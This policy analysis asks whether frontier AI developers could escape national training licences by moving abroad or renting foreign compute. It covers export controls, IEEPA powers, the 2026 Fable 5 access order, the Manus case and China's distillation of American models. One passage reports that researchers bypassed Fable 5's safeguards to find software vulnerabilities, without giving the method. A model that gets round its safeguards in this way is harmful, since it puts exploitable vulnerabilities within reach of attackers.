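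The federal bills would be harder to escape this way. A Norwegian subsidiary that supplied its finished model to an American parent would probably be "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so the FRONTIER Act would cover it directly. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to a developer's affiliates, so the government could forbid the parent to use the model even if it couldn't stop the training. The AI Kill Switch Act also counts affiliates' revenue.

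Export controls depend on a company's ultimate parent, so a Chinese company can't avoid them by ordering chips through a Norwegian subsidiary. Eight American companies have licence-free access to chips in the UAE, which they could lose by moving their headquarters out of the United States. G42, by contrast, may have to become an American company to keep its access.

None of these tests works well when a developer moves its parent company abroad and leaves everything else in place. American tax law has had a rule for such moves since 2004. If a foreign company acquires an American one and the American company's former shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new parent, the law generally taxes that parent as an American company. The rule exempts groups with substantial business in the new parent's country. Congress could write a similar rule for AI, so that a developer's duties would continue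 after it registered a new parent abroad.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose basing regulation on characteristics of the company. Their sample definition covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The rules would apply to all of the company's risky activities, whichever model is involved.

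Critics complain mainly that compute thresholds miss dangerous models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Counting operations is also difficult. A law has to specify whether to include those used to generate synthetic training data or to repeat part of a failed training run, because developers have a reason to choose whichever answer keeps them below the threshold.

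Some risks come from how a developer behaves rather than from any one model. A developer might guard an important algorithm badly, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a product's safety depends on how the whole firm behaves, and contrast it with drug approval, where the product stays much the same once it is on sale. Their approach is compatible with mild rules, such as simple disclosure, or severe ones, such as the kind of constant inspection that nuclear power stations face, and they do not choose between them.

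Under an entity-based rule, a developer couldn't escape by splitting one training run between Texas and Norway, or by training several models that each stayed just below the threshold. But it could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries. For example, a company that spent $1.5 billion a year might split the money equally among three subsidiaries, so that none spent more than $500 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to treat such companies as one:

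- Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold the owners of a sham company responsible for its debts.
- Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies.
- Labour law asks whether several companies operate as a single enterprise.
- Banking regulators look at whether they are under common control.

They also expect this sort of trick to be obvious, because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

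This works well against a company that splits up inside the United States, but less well against one that goes abroad. The sample definition doesn't say whether foreign spending counts, so courts might presume that it doesn't. Piercing the corporate veil is also slow and usually requires proof that the owners abused the corporate form. Congress could avoid both problems by specifying that a group's worldwide spending counts. Even then, the rule would not cover a new foreign company that nobody in the old group controlled.

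### Could the US government stop a developer from leaving?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers a company that wants to escape the American government's control altogether. The company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights. Redwood Research argues that the president could block most of this without asking Congress.

A developer that tried to move abroad would first face export controls. Shipping chips to its own data centre in another country would still count as exporting them, so the government could require a licence and refuse to grant one. If the developer left its chips behind and tried to buy new ones abroad, the government could threaten to cut off chipmakers' access to American equipment and software.

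The second power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law. After declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, a president can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A company could hardly leave without such transactions, because it would need foreign land, suppliers and bank accounts. Any major international bank that helped it would risk its own business in the United States.

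The company could not leave secretly either. Redwood Research notes that smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier developer would need to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would also have to know about the plan.

The argument is convincing for a whole company that tries to leave suddenly, but a company could move gradually. Suppose a developer has 1 million chips in the United States, doubles its total every year, and puts half the new ones in countries where it needs no licence. After three years it has 8 million chips, 3.5 million of them abroad, without having moved any out of an American data centre. Redwood Research expects even a gradual move to cause a substantial backlash, and cites the Biden-era rule that would have kept half of each large company's computing power in the United States. But the Trump administration decided in May 2025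 not to enforce that rule, and in July 2026 made it easier for American companies to build in the UAE. The government could still refuse further chips once it noticed the pattern. That would stop the developer growing abroad, but the 3.5 million chips already there would remain.

Staff are harder to stop from leaving. Redwood Research concedes that its measures probably wouldn't prevent individuals from leaving with their own money, but it doubts they would remember enough to compete. Anthropic's history is a reason to take departing staff more seriously, because former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 and it released its first Claude model two years later. But they did so in the United States, with American investors and chips. Mistral is a closer parallel, because researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in 2023, although they were not escaping an American licence.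 It has remained much smaller than the leading American developers.

Departing employees could do more if they took model weights with them. That would usually violate their contracts and trade secret law, but the export control category for model weights ended with the Biden-era rule. The government would need a new control to restrict exports of frontier model weights as it does exports of chips.

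A developer could also go to court. The Supreme Court has ruled that IEEPA doesn't allow tariffs, but Redwood Research points out that tariffs are taxes, while blocking a transaction is an outright restriction. That distinction is sound, since the Act expressly allows the president to block and prohibit transactions. A developer might do better by arguing that the supposed threat came from an American company's business decision, not from abroad. It could also argue that weights are "informational materials", which the Act protects. Federal judges relied on that protection in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's TikTok ban. No court has decided whether the protection covers model weights.

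Political will is the hardest part to judge. Redwood Research cites support in both parties for keeping AI in the United States, and Trump's threat to tax foreign data centres fits its prediction. But these powers are discretionary, and a president who disliked a licensing law might sympathise with a developer and let it leave. Supporters of licensing would be safer with a law that covered foreign training than with one that relied on the president to keep developers at home.

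### Anthropic and the June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order applied even to its own foreign employees in the United States.

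The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied, but it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It called the order a misunderstanding and later said that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

The government gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain the company's product.

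Both grounds were open to challenge. Mayer Brown thinks this was the first time the department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its weights or source code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if no underlying technology was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which implied that BIS lacked that power. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

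Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed the government had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act. But the company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court ruled on the claim.

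The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about security problems and computing power for government research. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

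No developer is known to have moved because of the order, and another AI company agreed, at the government's request, to release its next models first to a small group of partners. But the order lasted only 18 days, which is too short to plan a move. At $500 million a month, an outage of that length would cost the developer in the earlier example about $300 million, while moving its training would cost $2 billion. A foreign subsidiary would not have helped Anthropic, because the order also covered transfers between other countries.

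The episode supports Redwood Research's view that the executive branch can act within hours and that a large developer will obey, even when the legal basis is doubtful. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer resisted. The government was also restricting access to two products, which is much easier than stopping a company from building data centres abroad over several years.

The order may have made the United States slightly less attractive. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign researchers could not use the company's best models. A licensing system that excluded foreign staff for longer would give them a reason to work elsewhere. Anthropic still supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with clear procedures.

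### Manus leaves China

The Chinese government has gone further than the American one in pursuing a company that left. The company, Manus, makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research with little supervision. It builds them on other companies' models and doesn't train frontier models, so it had no large data centres to move.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus |
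| July 2025 | Manus closed its offices in China, laid off dozens of employees and then moved to Singapore |
| December 2025 | Meta announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion |
| January 2026 | China's commerce ministry began an investigation |
| March 2026 | Officials summoned the two founders to Beijing and later barred them from leaving the country |
| 27 April 2026 | China's economic planning agency ordered the parties to undo the sale |
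| June 2026 | Meta shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems |
| 1 September 2026 | Manus resumed independent operations |
| October 2026 | Manus's parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million |

Manus's move to Singapore worked at first. *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, says the move let the company get around both American limits on investment in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad. Manus did this without asking the Chinese authorities. Ekonomim's *2 milyar dolarlık Meta anlaşması çöktü* says the move also gave Manus access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

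Beijing stopped Manus's sale to Meta even though Manus was legally a Singaporean company. Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer who works on China, said that regulators had "looked straight through the Singapore holding structure" to the technology's Chinese origin, according to Fortune (2026). Carl Li of the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun said other facts could now matter, including where the founders live, where the company did its main research and how it reorganised itself abroad.

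The founders' presence in China probably mattered more than any legal theory. AsiaOne's *Meta pokes holes in China's great AI firewall* pointed out in April that Beijing had limited leverage over Meta, because Facebook and Instagram don't operate in China. Beijing also had no direct authority over a Singaporean company. But the founders went to Beijing when officials summoned them, and then couldn't leave the country. American officials have no comparable power to keep founders in the country during a regulatory review.

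China's order cancelled Manus's sale to Meta but did not require the company to return to China. Its founders and investors bought it back, and the founders still run it. But Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led its new funding round, and the Chinese technology company Tencent was among the other investors, according to Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026). In June, Manus had been considering becoming a joint venture registered in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus kept its independence but lost the American buyer that its move had helped it find.

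The Manus case shows that a government can pursue a company after it has changed its registration and moved most of its staff. It is weaker evidence that a country can keep development at home. Beijing acted only after Manus had left, and its aim was to keep technology from coming under American control, not to enforce a safety rule. Ben Chester Cheong, who teaches at the Singapore University of Social Sciences, expects Chinese companies to keep moving to Singapore but thinks they may need to show that their management, research and data have really moved.

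### Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are based in China, but their Singaporean subsidiaries have received AI services from OpenAI and Google. Both suppliers confirmed this to the Financial Times, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies among those it accuses of links to the Chinese military.

The sales were legal. American export controls restrict named companies and certain places, but not Singapore, so a subsidiary registered there can sign contracts that its parent in China can't. The Next Web adds that the rules do block direct access to a few of the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 and Mythos.

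OpenAI imposed a stricter limit on Alibaba, one of the three. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* reports that OpenAI told the newspaper it had suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba the month before. The company made this decision itself, and no export rule is known to have required it.

An exporter would need a licence to ship advanced chips to the same subsidiaries because their ultimate parents are in China. A subsidiary can therefore count as Chinese under the rule for chips but Singaporean under the rule for most AI services. American politicians are now debating whether to restrict AI models the way they restrict chips, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

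Singapore's position also depends on how other governments treat it. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the country as attractive to Chinese AI companies that want to appear global, but warns that "neutrality is not insulation". The United States could also tighten the rules for Singaporean companies if it decided that too many Chinese companies were using Singapore to reach restricted technology.

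These sales don't show that a developer could escape a training licence through a subsidiary, because buying an AI service is very different from training a frontier model. The ultimate-parent test is more relevant, but it has a large gap because it governs who may receive chips, and a company can train a model on chips it never receives. Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, were doing this in Southeast Asian data centres in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

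## Can a developer escape by renting computing power abroad?

Renting computing power is the easiest way to move a training run abroad. The developer signs a contract with a foreign data centre company, sends over its code and data, and directs the run from its existing office. When the run ends, the developer copies the weights home and stops paying rent, and its customers notice no change.

Renting also avoids the largest cost of moving, the $2 billion that the developer in the earlier example paid to save $1.6 billion a year. Infobae put the cost of running the chips for GPT-6 Astra at $500 million to $1 billion, based on an hourly price for each chip. If the developer rented chips abroad for $750 million a year, it would be $850 million ahead after a year, even if its chips at home stood idle. It would more likely use those chips to serve customers, which would offset some of the rent.

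The developer would save this money only if the licence depended on the place of training. The developer would also have to find enough chips. Astra used more than 100,000, and few data centres outside the United States could hold that many. No data centre company keeps 100,000 chips idle, so a developer would probably have to reserve them long in advance and commit to paying for several years. Renting at that scale therefore has many of the same delays and costs as building a data centre.

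### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

The best evidence that developers can train on rented foreign chips comes from China. But Chinese developers went abroad because American export controls kept the best chips out of their country, not to avoid a safety licence. China's rules on generative AI gave them no reason to go, because training a model abroad doesn't exempt it from those rules.

From October 2023, American rules required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to another country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't say whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and rented them to a Chinese company. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for the chips then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand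 were regularly among the ten largest importers. Import figures alone can't show how many of those chips served Chinese customers remotely, how many served other customers and how many were smuggled into China.

ByteDance seems to have been one of the largest renters. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described it as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centres over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. His figure probably includes unfinished sites, because DC Byte counted only about 1.6 gigawatts in Johor in 2024, most of it still planned or under construction.

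The Irish Times reported that Chinese companies did more of their training abroad after April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The timing is consistent with a chip shortage causing the shift.

A developer that can't get good chips at home has a much stronger reason to go abroad than one that has to wait three months for a licence. The Chinese cases show that companies can train models by renting computing power abroad, but they are therefore a poor guide to how many would do it to avoid a licence. An American developer might also find it easier to rent than the Chinese companies did, because suppliers would have less reason to fear trouble with the US government.

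### Kimi K3 and the servers in Thailand

The most disputed case is Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, in the summer of 2026. American officials and journalists have since made several claims about the chips Moonshot used to train it.

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, alleged in a post on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips. He also alleged that it had used GB300 systems in Thailand to train its models, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. The GB300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which exporters can't send to Chinese companies without a licence. Ferreira (2026) also reports, in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, that the US government claims Moonshot both bought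 Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. No court is known to have tested either allegation.

Whether a company buys or rents servers matters legally. If a supplier sent GB300 servers to Moonshot without a licence, it broke a clear rule. But in the summer of 2026, many lawyers thought a Chinese company could lawfully rent the same servers in Thailand. So Kratsios's claim about Thailand could be true even if neither Moonshot nor its supplier broke the law.

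The technology publication The Information gave a different account, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Asianet Newsable's summary, Moonshot combined computing power from at least two Chinese cloud providers because neither had enough Blackwell chips, and its engineers improved the connections between the data centres. Chinese cloud providers also operate abroad, so this account could be compatible with training in Thailand.

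In November, Bloomberg reported on documents that appear to show Moonshot agreeing to rent 32 servers in China with B300 chips, another Blackwell model. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). If each server held the usual eight chips, the deal was for 256 chips, far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

Moonshot has reportedly also sought access to chips in Europe. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, describes this as an attempt to use a gap in American law, which at the time did not restrict cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot mainly wanted to run its existing models but also asked about clusters for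 training. Neither report establishes that Moonshot signed a contract.

The evidence that Moonshot trained K3 in Thailand is therefore mainly an official's allegation, but there is better evidence that the company was short of chips. The Information reported that demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within 48 hours, and that it is already looking for more Blackwell chips to train a larger successor. Chinese-made servers are little help, because customers reportedly wait up to six months for them.

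Even if all the allegations about chips are true, K3 doesn't show how good a model a company can make with rented chips alone. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, in this case Anthropic's. If he is right, K3's quality came partly from computing power that Anthropic had already paid for.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, supplies computing power and doesn't train frontier models itself. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products and that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Nvidia said it had found no reason to think anyone had diverted the chips.

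*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the US government has also wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. An investigation and a reported plan to blacklist the company don't establish that it broke the law. Whether it did would also depend on what happened to the chips. Sending them to China without a licence would be smuggling, but many companies considered it legal to rent them to Chinese customers from a data centre in Southeast Asia.

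### The November 2026 rule

The US government has now tried to restrict that business. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while the agency collects comments. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

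The threshold is 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP), the score that BIS uses to classify chips. Only chips that the restricted companies can use count towards it. A very large data centre that serves mostly European customers therefore doesn't need a licence under this part of the rule, as long as the chips available to its Chinese customers together stay below the threshold.

BIS also adds up computing power across linked data centres, which are separate sites that share resources and work "as a unified whole". Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) points out that a network connection is enough to link two sites. A company that spread one training run across many sites would have to connect them, so the rule would usually still apply.

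BIS now applies the ultimate-parent test to renting chips as well as buying them, so a Chinese company can't avoid the threshold through a subsidiary in Singapore. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a data centre may also need a licence even if its direct customer is not Chinese, because that customer may be training a model for a Chinese company.

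To enforce this, BIS relies on companies to check their customers' customers. Before Nvidia or a server company sells to a foreign data centre, it must ask how the data centre screens the customers who rent its chips, and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. BIS had already taken a similar approach in January 2026, when it made customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access a condition of some licences to sell chips in China, according to the Federal Register.

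A data centre needs permission to start renting computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company after the chips arrive, even if it had no part in importing them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule makes no exception for foreign data centres that American companies run. Oracle or Google would therefore need permission to rent ByteDance that much computing power from a data centre in Malaysia.

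An exception covers computers that only recommend products, services or content. ByteDance could keep renting chips to choose which videos TikTok users see, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. It couldn't use this exception to train or run a model that generates new text or pictures.

Data centres that already served restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so they might keep their existing chips but lose access to new ones. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

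The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high, regardless of who will use them. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. The reports must name the buyer, its ultimate parent and any other users, and give the destination, product, quantity and date, according to the National Law Review (2026).

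### How much training fits under the threshold

BIS didn't translate the threshold into numbers of chips, but the National Law Review has done so.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Developers never get the full speed from a large group of chips, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent of full speed, 758 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second:

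10^25 operations ÷ (3 × 10^17 operations a second) = 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or a little over a year

A run of 10^26 operations would take ten times as long, more than ten years. A Chinese company could therefore stay within the limit and rent enough computing power to train a model near the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, though slowly. A model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would be obsolete before its training finished. The 25,000 chips that could reach 10^26 operations in just under four months would have a combined score of about 396 million TPP, 33 times the limit.

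Using 8-bit numbers, as many developers now do for much of their training, would roughly halve these times, because an H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second on them. The smaller run would then take about six months and the larger one about five years. The limit still prevents the largest runs, but what a company can train within it depends partly on the numerical precision it uses.

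The rule also applies in the same way to uses other than training, such as answering customers' questions, which can easily take more than 758 H100s. This makes sense if the aim is to limit Chinese companies' use of American chips in general. A rule meant only to enforce training licences could have a much higher threshold.

The threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP a year that the Biden-era Diffusion Rule would have let exporters send a customer without a licence. However, that rule counted shipments, while the new one counts the computing power that restricted companies can use.

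### Whether BIS can regulate a service

BIS can regulate exports of goods, software and technology, including their transfer within a foreign country. When a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays there and the company receives only the results of the calculations. BIS used to advise that its rules didn't cover providing computing power in this way, because the provider doesn't send the customer anything subject to those rules. WilmerHale therefore questions whether the law allows every part of the new rule.

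BIS formally regulates the chips, not the computing service. Before the chips leave for Malaysia, it asks what the data centre will use them for. This is a fairly ordinary use of its powers, as it has long done the same with goods that could help to make weapons. Its position is weaker when the chips are already in Malaysia and the data centre takes on a Chinese customer. BIS counts this as a "transfer (in-country)" because the use has changed, even though the chips stay in the same building under the same owner.

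According to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, the House of Representatives voted overwhelmingly in January 2026 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. BIS had argued for the bill, which also suggests that it doesn't already have this power, though an agency may support a bill merely to remove doubt about a power it has. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

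BIS also says its 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company used more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power, and it urges companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past projects "contestable". In May 2025, BIS had described training models for Chinese companies through cloud providers as a red flag for possible weapons or military intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A red flag is much weaker than a general ban, so companies could reasonably have thought ordinary commercial training was legal.

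A court might not settle this soon. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, and a data centre that sues could lose favour with the agency that approves its chips. WilmerHale reads the rule as the product of a disagreement within the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

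The rule also has a gap inside the United States. The National Law Review points out that chips in an American data centre have not left the country, so the rule doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents them there. The rule would stop that company from renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia without a licence but not from renting them in Texas, although other laws may restrict it.

### Could a licensing country use the same method on its own developers?

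The new rule would change almost nothing for an American developer that wanted to escape a training licence at home, because it counts computing power rented to Chinese companies, not to American ones. An American cloud company can also send chips to Malaysia without a licence, so an American developer could rent them there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the UAE has a separate licence requirement, but OpenAI and seven other American companies are exempt from it.

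The US government could write a similar rule for its own developers. Suppose Congress required a licence for every training run above 10^26 operations inside the United States, and a developer in San Francisco responded by renting 100,000 chips in Norway. If the government had copied the rule, Nvidia would have to check that anyone renting that many chips from the Norwegian data centre had a training licence if American law required one. The data centre would need permission before renting chips it already had to an unlicensed developer. If it did so without permission, it could lose access to new chips, which would probably matter more to it than one customer.

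This rule could exempt most people who rent chips. A data centre's operator knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so it can calculate the maximum number of operations without looking at the customer's work. BIS's current threshold is a combined score of 12 million TPP. Chips at that threshold could perform at most about 9.5 × 10^25 operations in a year, even at full speed on 4-bit numbers, the shortest that Blackwell chips handle. A customer below the threshold would therefore need more than a year to complete a run of 10^26 operations, the size that requires a licence.

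But the method would be a roundabout way for the United States to control an American company. It puts the duty on suppliers because the US government has little power over a developer in Beijing. The government can fine a developer in San Francisco, give it orders and question its staff, so Congress could instead apply the licence to any training the company directs or pays for, wherever the chips are. That would avoid asking Norwegian companies to enforce American safety law against American customers, which Norway might resent.

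Customer checks could still help the government discover training that a developer had not reported. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed something close to this. American cloud companies, and foreign resellers of their services, would have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal is not known to have become a final rule, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

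The 2024 proposal would not have revealed that an American developer was training abroad, because it covered only foreign customers. It relied on emergency powers meant for foreign threats. To support a domestic licence, Congress would have to require reports about American customers as well, including those who rented computing power in American cloud companies' data centres abroad. A Norwegian company selling its own service from its own data centre would still not have to report unless the United States made reporting a condition of supplying it with chips.

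The Remote Access Security Act would not provide this power either. It concerns foreign adversaries, and a developer in San Francisco is not one.

Most other countries couldn't make foreign data centres cooperate in this way, because they don't control the supply of chips. Britain, for example, could require reports from cloud companies operating there, but it would have little power over a data centre in Malaysia.

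Host governments may learn more about who uses their data centres. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Those figures would show where a large training run could happen, but another government would also need to know who had rented the chips.

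## Would strict licensing help China even if no developer moved?

Strict licensing could reduce the United States' lead over China even if every American developer stayed at home. American developers would wait for approval while Chinese ones kept working, and customers might switch to Chinese models. This argument is harder to answer than the prediction that companies will leave, because applying the law to American developers abroad would not slow developers in China.

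David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has said that the US is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. His worry applies to licensing only if licences cause long delays, Chinese developers are close behind and can keep advancing while American ones wait, and customers are willing and able to switch to them.

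### The size of the lead

American developers have built every leading model since 2023, as measured by Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours estimates the gap at about six and a half months, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead.

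These figures may understate the American lead. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead for this reason, based on its author's personal estimate.

As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a seven-month gap usually means that American models were as good seven months ago as the best Chinese models are now. Chinese developers could take more or less than seven months to reach today's American level, depending on their chips, staff and methods.

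### One delay or a delay for every model

The table shows how much of the American lead would remain if a licence delayed every American developer once while Chinese developers kept their usual pace. It uses the shortest, average and longest gaps that Epoch AI found.

| Delay | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3 months left | 6 months left | 13 months left |
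| Four months | None left | 3 months left | 10 months left |
| Twelve months | China ahead by 8 months | China ahead by 5 months | 2 months left |

A one-month wait would make little difference. A four-month wait would use up more than half of the average lead, and on these assumptions a year's wait would usually put China ahead.

Whether the delays accumulate matters even more. Suppose American developers build a new generation of models every six months, and licensing each release takes three months. If they work on the next generation while they wait, every release comes three months late, so the lead falls from seven months to four and stays there.

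Now suppose they need a licence before each training run and can't apply until the previous run has finished. The licence still takes three months, but the delay now recurs, so the lead keeps shrinking, unlike in the first case. Each generation takes nine months instead of six, which means they lose four months of progress a year. A seven-month lead would be gone in 21 months.

A release licence would also let developers keep using their newest models internally. The gap between the American and Chinese models on sale would shrink, but American developers would know as much as before and could build on that knowledge. This would be more reassuring to people worried about military or scientific leadership than to those worried about sales.

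According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to help build the next. Developers could continue other work during the wait, so the loss should be smaller than in the example.

### What Chinese developers learn from American models

The table leaves out any slowdown Chinese developers would face without new American models to learn from. One way they learn is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Many developers do this legitimately, for example to make a smaller version of their own model, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The dispute is over companies that distill a rival's model without permission.

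Anthropic says this has happened on a large scale. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* reports that the company found more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and blamed the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. ChinaTalk adds that MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of those exchanges, and that Alibaba ran a campaign of 151 million more. Anthropic wants tighter controls on China, so it has an interest in publicising these cases. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved.

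The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to estimate that improvement. ChinaTalk describes its method:

1. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even including what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Going by how models have improved with more computing power in the past, that advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.
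3. Evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments suggests that distillation recovers about six and a half months of this.

The result is close to the gap that Epoch AI measured, but the match doesn't confirm the last step. Better engineering or leaked ideas could have narrowed the gap by the same amount.

Followers have other advantages besides distillation. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. The developers can copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and by waiting a few months they can buy training data and practice tasks for their models more cheaply. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives an example from outside China. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind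 had published only limited information.

If Chinese developers depend on American progress this much, the last row of the table is too pessimistic. They could use American models to catch up, but would have more trouble using them to get ahead. IFP estimates that without that help they would be about 13 months behind. If all American progress stopped for a year, they would roughly catch up rather than take the five-month lead shown in the table.

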